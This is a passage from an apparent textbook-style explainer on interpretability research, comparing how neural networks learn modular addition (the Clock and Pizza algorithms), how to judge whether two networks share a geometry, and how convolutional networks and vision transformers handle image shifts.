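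The ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, and what remains contains a wave of twice the frequency. The doubled output phases make these double-frequency waves add up across neurons while the other components cancel. The formula |cos t| − |sin t| is the crudest version of this sum, using four neurons with phases 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and output weights +1, −1, +1 and −1.

A negative value of cos(w(a − b)/2) is harmless. It flips the sign of every neuron's input, which is the same as adding 180 degrees to every phase. This shifts the doubled phases by 360 degrees, so they do not change.

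In Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum over real neurons differs from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent at each of its four frequencies. They trained 150 more networks from other random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matches its main output frequency, and in 78 of those 100 the phase-doubling relation fits with an R² above 0.9 at every frequency. So the account holds by a strict standard for about half of the networks, and approximately for more of them.

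These networks also support the symmetry argument about frequencies. Each seed gave a new initialization and training split, and across all the networks the learned frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values. Most networks used three to five frequencies.

Surprisingly, the logits of the main constant-attention network fit the Clock formula with an R² of 0.98 and the Pizza formula with only 0.86. Yip and colleagues trace this to the linear half of the ReLU. Since ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2, each neuron's output splits into an absolute value and a linear part. The absolute values alone give logits that fit the Pizza formula at 0.99 and the Clock formula at 0.85, as expected. The linear part adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This term is the accompanying pizza again. It is largest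 where the main term is weakest, so the total hardly depends on a − b, as in the Clock formula.

A network can thus average two points inside the circle, as the Pizza does, and still produce nearly the same logits as the Clock. Model A's logits, by contrast, depend strongly on a − b. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01, and the smaller value would leave the weak second frequency in place. If so, constant attention alone does not produce the Pizza's characteristic logits. This explanation remains a guess, because the two sets of networks also differ in the length of training and in whether the input includes an equals sign.

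### Telling the two networks apart

Zhong and colleagues trained Models A and B the same way, with a learning rate of 0.001 and all the training cells in a single batch. They discarded runs that got any held-out sum wrong and defined two metrics to classify the rest automatically.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. If Q is the logit of answer c for the inputs a and b, it is the average over 100 random triples (a, b, c) of

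(∂Q/∂E_a · ∂Q/∂E_b) / (|∂Q/∂E_a| |∂Q/∂E_b|),

the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent.

For the Clock on one circle, the formula's gradients point in the directions w(c − b) and w(c − a). The cosine between them is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model B's 33 per cent is too far from zero to be sampling noise, so it is not a pure Clock. Model A's wiring almost guarantees a score near 100 per cent, because its logits depend on E_a and E_b almost entirely through their sum. The metric confirms that Model A adds its embeddings, which we already knew, but it is weak evidence of what the ReLU layer then does with them.

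Distance irrelevance measures how far the logit of the correct answer varies for reasons other than a − b. Let L(i, j) be that logit for the inputs i and j. The metric is

q = [(1/p) Σ_d std_i L(i, i + d)] / [std_{i,j} L(i, j)],

the average spread among pairs with the same difference d, divided by the spread over all pairs. A perfect Pizza scores 0, because its correct logits depend only on the difference. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues count 0 to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of the Clock. If the two metrics disagree, they let a low distance irrelevance decide for the Pizza, and they use a high gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock.

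A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, so both spreads would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Model B's score comes from variation that the Clock formula does not predict, because its correct logits vary with a + b. The conjectured cause is imperfect scoring in the last step. Since the metric is a ratio, it measures the share of the variation associated with a − b, not the size of the variation.

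A more direct test compares the formulas with the logits. Zhong and colleagues kept only two principal components of Model A's embedding at a time, which leaves a single circle, and computed all 205,379 logits. They then measured how much of the variance each formula explains:

| Circle of Model A | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| k = 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
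| k = 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock formula would explain about 80 per cent of the logits of a network that implemented the Pizza algorithm perfectly, because the two formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). The 75 per cent for the Clock is therefore not evidence that the network partly uses the Clock algorithm.

With only one circle kept, Model A got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With the first six principal components, which hold three circles, Model A reached 91.4 per cent and Model B 100 per cent. Elsewhere, the paper reports 99.7 per cent for Model A's three main circles and does not explain the difference. Either figure supports the view that the circles compensate for each other's weak pairs.

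Together, these results are good evidence that Model A's individual circles work as the Pizza formula describes. The evidence that Model B is a Clock is weaker. It consists of the absence of the Pizza's pattern and a resemblance to the network of Nanda and colleagues, and even that network multiplies in attention at only two of its five frequencies.

### Turning the attention up gradually

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale. In between, Zhong and colleagues replaced each head's attention matrix M with

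M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 0 the attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is ordinary learned attention. (When Yip and colleagues describe this experiment, they give the scale the other way round.) Putting these weights into the formula for a head's output gives

(1 − α/2)(V_a + V_b) + α(A − ½)(V_a − V_b).

The attention rate α therefore controls how much of the product reaches the ReLU layer compared with the sum. The ratio of the product's coefficient to the sum's is 0 at α = 0, about 0.67 at α = 0.5, and 2 at α = 1.

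They trained many one-layer transformers of width 128 with the attention rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. Among those with circular embeddings, low rates produced the high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance characteristic of the Pizza algorithm, while high rates produced the pattern characteristic of the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. The same transition appeared when they replaced the ReLU with a smoother function (GeLU), gave a and b separate embedding tables, or added an equals sign to the input.

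A network with α = 0 cannot multiply in its attention layer, so it cannot implement the Clock in the usual way. A network with α = 1 can implement either algorithm, because a head that scores both positions equally has constant attention. Its tendency towards the Clock must therefore come from the training process. The boundary between the two algorithms at intermediate α is more informative, since every network with α above zero can multiply, yet many still learn the Pizza.

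In a second set of runs, with widths between 32 and 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the Clock took over, and the boundary between the two algorithms was close to a straight line. Zhong and colleagues argue that the Pizza gains more from width than the Clock because it relies on the linear layers and the ReLU. In a wider network the linear layers output longer vectors and can do more, but each attention weight is still a single number.

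The explanation fits the direction of the change, but every network had four heads, whatever its width. Training networks with more heads at the same width would test the explanation. If the number of attention weights is the bottleneck, the boundary should move back towards lower attention rates.

If the boundary keeps rising with width, a wide enough transformer should learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. They tested this at width 1,024 and α = 1 and, after several attempts, obtained a circular network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent, both well inside the Pizza range. Constant attention is therefore not necessary for the Pizza. The need for several attempts suggests that other outcomes are common at that width, but they do not report how common.

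### Runs that do not fit

The diagram of Clocks and Pizzas covers a minority of the trained networks. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers that got every sum right had circular embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues left the others out of the main plots. The share was 9.95 per cent with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four. The attention rate may determine whether a network with circular embeddings uses the Clock or the Pizza, but some other factor determines whether the embeddings are circular.

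These low shares depend partly on how circularity is defined. For each of the first four principal components of the embedding, circularity is the share of the component that a single frequency accounts for. A network counts as circular if the average is at least 99.5 per cent. This strict standard can reject networks that do have circles. If two circles are almost equally large, the principal components can mix them, so that each component contains two frequencies. The test can also be too lenient. It does not check that every cosine comes with a matching sine, so a number line that follows a single wave could pass. The real share of networks with circles could be higher than 34 per cent, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

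Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks near the boundary could run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. The network Nanda and colleagues studied looks somewhat like this, with multiplying heads at two frequencies and a plain sum at the rest. A single score averaged over all the circles in such a network could hide the split.

A network can also shift from one algorithm toward the other during training. In a transformer with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like dependence on a − b early on, which faded as training continued. This is plausibly because attention scores start out small, so the transformer begins with nearly equal weights on both positions and resembles Model A until its heads learn to vary those weights. If so, the Pizza is easier to find, and the Clock develops out of it when the attention layer is strong enough.

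How the embeddings of a and b are combined also matters, since concatenating them instead of adding them gives very different results even in networks without attention. Attention could also matter less than the names Clock and Pizza suggest, because both *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the supposed Clocks and Pizzas as one algorithm.

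## Check whether two networks have learned the same geometry

In the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the same networks, Models A and B, that Zhong and colleagues had published. Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the networks and using different standards for when two shapes count as the same.

### Standards of sameness

Suppose two networks each turn every input into a vector. Write one network's vectors as the rows of a table X and the other's as the rows of a table Y. The tables can match in at least four ways:

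- Up to rotation. A rotation or reflection, perhaps with a change of scale, turns X into Y. All distances between points then agree in proportion.
- Up to a linear map. Y = XM for some invertible matrix M. This also allows stretching, so a circle can match an ellipse. The next layer starts with a linear map of its own, so it can read the same information from either table.
- In topology. Only the numbers of separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities have to agree. These are the Betti numbers, which are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.
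- In output pattern. The logits agree, whatever happens inside.

The ideal Clock and the ideal Pizza differ by all four standards. Just after combining a and b on one circle, the Clock puts all 59 pairs with the same sum at a single point on the circle, while the Pizza spreads them along a line through the centre. No linear map, including a rotation, can turn either arrangement into the other. A linear map can't spread the Clock's single point into a line, and it sends the two ends of the Pizza's line to opposite points, while the Clock needs them at the same point. The topology also differs, since the Clock's points form a circle and the Pizza's form a disc, and the logits differ by a factor that depends on a − b. The dispute is therefore about whether trained networks resemble the ideal algorithms.

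Comparing two networks' geometry first requires lining up their inputs. If each number is matched with itself, no linear map takes a circle of frequency 17 to one of frequency 21, although the two circles differ only in where each number sits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remove this difference by listing the numbers in steps of d, where d times the frequency is 1 (mod 59). For frequency 17, d is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 1 (mod 59), and along this list the wave looks like one of frequency 1 in the usual order. This reordering is justified because multiplying every number by d preserves the addition table.

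However, each circle needs its own relabelling, so the comparison covers one circle at a time and leaves out how a network's circles fit together. A network whose circles cover each other's weak pairs would count as matching one whose circles do not.

Plots of principal components can also make similar networks look different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, includes a network for addition mod 91 whose embedding has circles of frequencies 35, 8 and 25. The first two components both have frequency 35 and trace a circle when plotted together. The first and third have frequencies 35 and 8 and trace a tangled curve. McCracken and colleagues conclude that this explains the non-circular embeddings of Zhong and colleagues. It explains some of the plots, but probably not why so few of the one-layer transformers passed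 the circularity test, since an embedding whose components were pure waves of different frequencies would have passed it.

### Simple neurons

McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected ReLU layers without attention. They found that the input to nearly every neuron in the first ReLU layer has the form

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), with w = 2πk/p,

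apart from a constant factor. A neuron of this kind is a simple neuron. Its output raises or lowers the logit of c in proportion to cos(wc + φ + ψ). If the two input phases are equal, the output phase is 2φ, which is the phase doubling that Yip and colleagues found under constant attention.

A neuron that receives the Clock's result would have a single wave in the sum, cos(w(a + b) + φ), as its input. Producing this second-order wave requires multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, whereas a simple neuron receives only first-order waves. If simple neurons fit the first layer well under learned attention, the attention has done little multiplying before that layer.

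McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with the fitted waves and checked whether accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. They tested ten learning rates and weight decays from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, with ten random starts for each combination, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a large part of this grid. In MLPs with up to four layers, first-order waves were enough in every layer. In transformers, first-order waves were enough only in the first layer, and later layers also needed second-order waves.

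The fit depends on width. In one-layer networks with 512 neurons, some neurons also responded to a second frequency, but this second response faded as the width increased towards 16,000.

### One algorithm, described coarsely

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks run the same algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the ordinary theorem, the remainders mod 7 and mod 13 determine the remainder mod 91, because 91 = 7 × 13. For example, a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10 (mod 91). Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, here a set of equally spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the two cosets share only one number mod 91.

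A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues replace the coset with an approximate coset, a set of numbers that sit next to each other on a learned circle. For frequency 17, the numbers nearest to 0 are 7 and 52, then 14 and 45, so {45, 52, 0, 7, 14} is an approximate coset. Each frequency gives high scores to one such set around the right answer, and the sum of the scores is highest at the number where the sets overlap.

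The account also predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose m frequencies are drawn at random and each adds cos(w(c − a − b)) to the logit of c. The right answer then scores m. McCracken and colleagues estimate that, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p, where ln p is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. Model A has three main frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' network has five. In MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with p.

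The derivation is a heuristic because it treats cosines as parabolas and assumes that frequencies are independent. The second assumption fails in trained networks. Across 100,000 random starts with p = 91, every frequency turned up about equally often, but networks with frequency 2 were less likely to also have 1 or 4. Training therefore seems to produce some sets of frequencies more often than others.

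The fact that the Clock and the Pizza both fit this description means less than the word "universal" suggests. McCracken and colleagues remark in their proof that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The description rules out a memorized table and any solution that does not use waves, but it cannot distinguish between two wave-based solutions that combine a and b differently.

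It even covers networks with very different numbers of circles. One-layer networks that receive symbols without an embedding table learn all of the roughly p/2 frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second layer cuts the number to a few. The embedding table is therefore itself an inductive bias, one that the symmetry of the data does not determine. McCracken and colleagues do not know why it has this effect.

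### Equal phases give a disc, independent phases a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use a finer standard. They take all the first-layer neurons with one frequency and ask what shape their inputs form together, as a and b run through all 3,481 pairs. Write θ_a = wa and θ_b = wb. The addition formula for cosines gives

N(a, b) = cos θ_a cos φ − sin θ_a sin φ + cos θ_b cos ψ − sin θ_b sin ψ.

Only φ and ψ differ from neuron to neuron. The inputs of the whole group are therefore a linear map of four numbers,

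(cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b, sin θ_b),

which give one point on a circle for a and one on a circle for b. All such pairs of points form a torus in four dimensions. If every neuron has φ = ψ, the terms combine into

N(a, b) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ,

and only two numbers remain. These are the coordinates of E_a + E_b, and they fill a disc, the one that the Pizza uses.

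The rest of the proof shows that the linear map loses no further information. Two neurons are enough for the disc, unless their phases are equal or opposite. The torus needs at least four, so the theorem's stated minimum of two neurons per group is too low there. If the phases are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the exceptional phases have probability zero.

Adding the two halves of the torus's coordinates, (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄), gives the disc. This projection folds the torus so that (a, b) and (b, a) land on the same point. The two shapes are different if sameness requires an invertible linear map between them, because no linear map can recover the torus's four dimensions from the disc's two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count them as the same class of shape because one is a projection of the other. That is a looser relation than sameness, since it holds between any shape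 and its projections.

The theorem covers equal phases and independent phases, but real phases can fall in between. If δ = φ − ψ, a neuron's input is cos(δ/2) times a wave in the coordinates of E_a + E_b, plus sin(δ/2) times a wave in those of E_a − E_b. The two waves have equal variance over all pairs, so the disc, which comes from E_a + E_b, accounts for a share of the variance equal to the average of cos²(δ/2). Two principal components explain all the variance when the phases are equal, whereas four explain 25 per cent each when the phases are independent, because the average is then one half. The share explained by the first two components therefore measures how well the phases agree.

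The phases also affect the logits. The input of a simple neuron can be written as

2 cos((θ_a − θ_b + δ)/2) · cos((θ_a + θ_b + φ + ψ)/2).

By the integral from Yip and colleagues, neurons that share one value of δ together give the logit of c an amount proportional to

|cos((w(a − b) + δ)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

If δ is zero for all neurons, this is the Pizza formula. If δ is spread evenly around the circle, the first factor averages 2/π for every pair, which leaves the Clock formula. So a network can produce the Clock's logits with one ReLU layer and no multiplication in the attention if its neurons have independent phases. Logits that don't depend on a − b are therefore weak evidence that a network uses the Clock's mechanism.

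### Tests on trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran the analysis on the released Models A and B. The first two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance for the frequency 17 neurons in Model A and the frequency 21 neurons in Model B. If the neurons are simple, the phases for a and b typically differ by less than about 12 degrees, or two places on a circle of 59 numbers. In both networks the neurons were most active when a was close to b. This is the first description of a disc in Model B and the strongest evidence against reading that model as a pure Clock, but it covers only one frequency in each network.

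They then trained networks of four designs, each from many random starts. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a ReLU layer, while MLP-Concat joins them end to end into a vector twice as long. The other two designs are the transformers with constant attention and learned attention. The appendix lists 703 networks per design, but the main text seems to give 703 as the total.

For each neuron they recorded the pair (a, b) that activates it most. A simple neuron peaks where wa = −φ and wb = −ψ, so neurons with equal phases peak on the line a = b. To compare the resulting distributions they used the maximum mean discrepancy,

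MMD² = E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(y, y′)] − 2 E[s(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from one distribution, y and y′ from the other, and s is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. The result is 0 for identical distributions and can never exceed √2, or about 1.41. They also applied it to the two metrics with which Zhong and colleagues tell Clocks from Pizzas, computing gradient symmetricity over every triple (a, b, c) instead of a sample of 100.

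| Designs compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.0338 | 0.7750 | 0.2078 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.0968 | 1.2725 | 0.7534 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.1239 | 0.9688 | 0.7079 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Concat | 0.1723 | 1.2360 | 1.0990 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.1987 | 1.3503 | 1.2255 |
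| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.2889 | 1.3471 | 1.2488 |

A figure caption in the paper gives 0.0237 instead of 0.0338 for the two attention designs. The software set the similarity scale separately for each comparison, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, especially between columns. Still, the two attention designs are the closest pair in every column.

The last test used persistent homology, which connects points within a growing distance and records the holes that survive over a wide range of distances. In networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 random starts each, the first layer was mostly a disc in MLP-Add and both attention designs, and a torus in MLP-Concat. Later layers and logits formed circles or discs.

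This method has a weakness when applied to logits. Under the Pizza formula, the logits of one frequency lie at distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, which ranges from 0.027 to 1 for p = 59, so they form a ring with a small hole. Under the Clock formula, they all lie at distance 1. Unless the method is very precise, the ring looks like a disc, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the discs they checked by hand to small holes. Treating the ring and the circle as the same discards the dependence on a − b, which distinguished Model A from Model B.

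### How far the result goes

The two attention designs are close but not the same. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, but with samples of up to 20,000 neurons even small differences can be, and neurons from the same network are not independent. The distance of 0.775 between the two designs on gradient symmetricity is a better reason not to treat them as the same, since it is more than half the distance between MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. The main text describes vector addition in both designs, but the appendix places them "far from vector addition" on the metrics.

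The training settings also differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained with Adam and an L2 penalty of 0.000001 for constant attention, 0.000025 for learned attention and 0.0001 for the MLPs. The learning rate was three times as high for learned attention as for constant attention. Their comparison therefore changes the attention design, the penalty and the learning rate at once, and the difference in penalty could either create a gap between the designs or hide one. All three penalties are also much weaker than the decay Zhong and colleagues used. The result for the released models does not have the problem of mismatched settings, because Zhong and colleagues trained both in the same way.

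Comparing averages for each network design may not be the right approach. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that every transformer with learned attention is a Clock, and they found a Pizza with ordinary attention at width 1,024. In the new runs, networks with learned attention were spread over a wide range of both metrics. Either a mixture of Clocks and Pizzas or a single algorithm with varying phases would produce that spread. It would help to sort the learned-attention networks by distance irrelevance and compare the phases of those with high and low scores.

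Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state that the Clock cannot occur under the assumptions of their theorem. This is true but uninformative, because a simple neuron by definition has no product of a and b. Their argument therefore depends on the evidence that neurons are simple, much of which comes from McCracken and colleagues, who are largely the same researchers.

In networks with learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few exceptions: first-layer neurons that combine the simple form with a second-order wave in a + b at the same frequency. They describe the attention as a weak nonlinearity. That matches the network of Nanda and colleagues, in which attention performed only part of the multiplication.

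Even if two networks had identical first-layer inputs, their logits could differ. The residual stream carries the attention's output past the ReLU layer to the unembedding, so a product computed by the attention can reach the logits without passing through any neuron. Yip and colleagues' constant-attention network produces Clock-like logits by another route. Model B has a disc at frequency 21 and correct logits that hardly depend on a − b.

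The two groups also define the Pizza differently. Zhong and colleagues identify it by its output pattern, because the circuits in real networks vary, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues identify it by the shape of the first-layer inputs. Model B is probably a Pizza by the second definition but not by the first. The evidence supports the intermediate claim that learned attention seldom replaces the disc with a circle before the first ReLU layer but can change the output pattern.

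### Adding or concatenating the embeddings

Concatenating the embeddings instead of adding them changes the learned geometry far more than changing the attention design does. The distance between MLP-Add and MLP-Concat, measured on the positions where neurons peak, is more than eight times the distance between the two attention designs.

Much of this comes from how each network combines its two inputs. In MLP-Add, a neuron with input weights u receives u · E_a + u · E_b. It applies the same function to both numbers, so φ and ψ must be equal and the torus is impossible. In MLP-Concat, the neuron receives u · E_a + v · E_b with separate weights u and v, so φ and ψ can vary independently.

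Constant attention lies in between. The attention adds M(E_a + E_b), for some matrix M, to a residual stream that already holds E_b. A neuron therefore receives u · ME_a + u · (E_b + ME_b), so its two phases can differ somewhat. This fits the measurements, in which the neurons in MLP-Add peaked exactly on the line a = b and those in the constant-attention networks were slightly more spread out.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen a similar contrast in networks without attention, all with the same data and training:

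- Model α adds the embeddings and has one ReLU layer.
- Model β adds the embeddings and has two ReLU layers.
- Model γ passes each embedding through the same linear layer, adds the results, and then has two ReLU layers.
- Model δ concatenates the embeddings and has one ReLU layer.

Model δ was less likely than Model α to have circular embeddings, and its logits depended much less on a − b, as the calculation above predicts for independent phases. Models β and γ were more like the Pizza than Model α was.

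Zhong and colleagues removed the second ReLU from one network of type β, and it still got every sum right, with a slightly lower loss. The second layer was in effect only an extra linear map, which one linear layer could have absorbed. They suggest that this extra layer explains why Model β leans towards the Pizza. If so, it did this by changing the course of training, since the trained network didn't need it.

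The strongest evidence of an inductive bias comes from a variant of Model α with separate embedding tables for a and b. This network could form a torus like Model δ by placing the circles for a and b in perpendicular planes, since adding perpendicular vectors keeps the same information as concatenating them. In the experiments, it instead behaved much like Model α. Zhong and colleagues also often found the two circles aligned in a transformer with separate tables, sometimes with one rotated relative to the other. A network that adds its embeddings thus tends towards the disc even when it could form a torus, and neither the addition table nor the limits of the architecture explain this tendency.

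### Permutations: matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to compose permutations, the ways of reordering a set of items. McCracken and colleagues recount that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that such networks use representations, which give each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The Clock is a special case, because rotation matrices do the same for modular addition. Stander and colleagues (2024) then examined networks trained under the same conditions and concluded that they use cosets.

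For permutations of three items, a coset circuit could use one coset containing all the permutations that send 3 to 1 and another containing all those that send 1 to 2. If b is in the first and a is in the second, applying b and then a sends 3 to 2. A few such facts identify the combined permutation.

The two readings overlap. The permutation matrix of a has a 1 in row 2 and column 1 exactly when a sends 1 to 2, so a neuron that responds to a coset also carries one entry of a representation. Researchers therefore cannot decide between the readings by finding such entries in the weights. They have to find out how the network combines these entries, for example by deleting parts of it and seeing which answers go wrong.

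McCracken and colleagues agree with Stander and conjecture that networks trained on any group (a set with a rule for combining its elements, such as adding numbers or composing permutations) will learn cosets or approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they acknowledge that the groups between modular addition and permutation groups remain untested. The definition of an approximate coset is also loose enough that the conjecture may be hard to refute.

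### Numbers in language models

The standard also matters outside toy tasks. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each period appears in language models' embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, taken in numerical order. Transformers, recurrent networks (which read text one token at a time and keep a running state) and older word embeddings all had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text had these peaks, with no network involved.

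A peak at period 10 suggests that the embedding encodes the last digit. Fu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the last digit from the embedding. They scored it on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Three networks of about 300 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens, had similar peaks but very different scores:

| Network | Score for the last digit |
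|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network with linear updates | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | near 0 |

The LSTM even had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer. Fu and colleagues prove that a signal at the period, or at a fraction of it such as 5 or 2, is necessary for a linear probe to work but not sufficient. In a one-dimensional version of their construction, a number n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, is placed at r + 3m. Then 47, 54 and 61 all land on 19, so no classifier can tell their last digits apart. Yet the average position of the numbers ending in r still rises by 1 with each step in r, so the signal at period 10 remains. If the 3 is replaced by 0, the ten classes separate perfectly, and the signal from the class averages is just as strong. The spectrum at period 10 depends only on these averages, but separation depends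 on how far apart they are compared with the spread inside each class.

When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall number frequencies, the transformer kept its peaks but the probe fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers between texts but kept their order, the score for the last digit fell from 85.4 to 28.8. The peaks therefore depend only on how often each number appears, while the separable classes also depend on the surrounding words and the other numbers nearby. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it, also allowed the LSTM to learn separable classes. Changing the optimizer had a smaller effect, whose direction depended on the architecture.

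Fu and colleagues criticize researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from a spectrum. The warning is fair, but it only partly applies to Nanda and colleagues, who also deleted frequencies and replaced the logits with the predicted waves. It applies more strongly to anyone who concludes that two networks have the same geometry because they have the same frequencies.

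When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition alone, the outcome depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. In nine-digit addition, each number takes up to three tokens of three digits, and every output token is a sum mod 1,000, apart from a carry. All these runs learned separable classes for the last digit. In three-digit addition, each number is a single token and the sums never exceed 999, so nothing wraps around. In these runs, the peaks changed with the optimizer and the random initialization, and the probes stayed near chance.

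## Compare convolutional networks with transformers on images

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if everything in it moves five pixels to the left, so shifting is a data symmetry of image classification. It is only approximate, unlike the symmetries of the addition table, because a shift pushes part of the picture out of the frame and photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Convolutional networks have most of this symmetry built in, while vision transformers have to learn it from images. If architecture shapes learned geometry, comparing the two designs should show it.

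### A convolution on six pixels

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, along the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Take a row of six pixels whose right end joins its left end, and a filter that subtracts from each pixel the pixel to its left:

| | Pixels | Output of the filter | Every second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, −3, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
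| Shifted by one | 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2, −3, 0 | 0, 1, −3 |
| Shifted by two | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, −3 | 0, 0, 2 |

When the pixels shift, the filter's outputs shift by the same amount, because the filter uses the same weights at every position. This property is called shift equivariance. Conversely, as we saw with the 59 numbers, any linear map that is shift-equivariant must share its weights in this way.

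The last column shows how a real network loses the symmetry. Most convolutional networks shrink the image by keeping only every second output (a stride of two). A shift by two pixels then moves the result by one place, but a shift by one pixel gives different numbers. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, halves the image five times, so its layers guarantee the symmetry only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

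The underlying problem is aliasing, where a fast pattern looks like a slow one because too few samples remain. On the six-pixel row, the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 becomes +1, +1, +1 after striding, or −1, −1, −1 if we first shift it by one pixel. Blurring the outputs before discarding half of them removes the fast patterns, and Zhang (2019) built this step, called BlurPool, into convolutional networks. Nonlinear steps also cause aliasing. The doubled frequency that a ReLU adds to a wave, which the Pizza relies on, may be too high for an image's pixel grid.

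### Patches and positions

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches, so that an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. One linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network then handles patches much as a language model handles words. Because the linear map is the same for every patch, this first step is a convolution with a stride of 16. Shifting the image by 16 pixels moves each patch one place along, but shifting it by one pixel changes the contents of every patch.

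Attention does not depend on where a patch lies. If we shuffle the patches, the outputs are the same vectors in shuffled order, so the network could not distinguish a face from the same face with its patches rearranged. The ViT therefore adds a trainable vector to each patch, the position embedding, which depends only on the patch's place in the image. These vectors start out random, and nothing in the architecture encodes that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

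Patch positions in a ViT are like the 59 number symbols. If we scrambled the patches of every training image in the same way, a ViT would learn equally well, because its position vectors start as independent random draws and the scrambling only reorders them. A convolutional network would do much worse. The ViT has to learn from images which patches are neighbours, and that an object means the same thing in one position as in another.

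Attention can still imitate a convolution if its heads attend to fixed nearby positions. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) makes this point and adds that a transformer does not have to do so. Whether it does depends on training.

### Centered kernel alignment

To compare the inner layers of two designs, researchers need a measure that works for layers with different numbers of neurons. The usual choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced. Run the same m images through both networks and write the activations of one layer from each as tables X and Y, with one row per image. Then K = XXᵀ lists how similar every two images are in the first layer, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. After subtracting averages so that every row and column sums to zero,

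CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables, and ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activations or rescaling them uniformly does not change it, but stretching them in one direction does. CKA therefore uses the first standard of sameness, agreement up to rotation and scale.

Learned circles show two weaknesses of CKA. If one network places the 59 numbers on a circle of frequency 17 and another places them on a circle of frequency 21, the shape is the same, but the CKA is exactly 0 because the two waves are uncorrelated. If two networks share a circle of radius 2, and each also has a circle of radius 1 whose frequency the other lacks, the CKA is 16/17, or about 0.94, so a small feature that the networks do not share hardly lowers the score.

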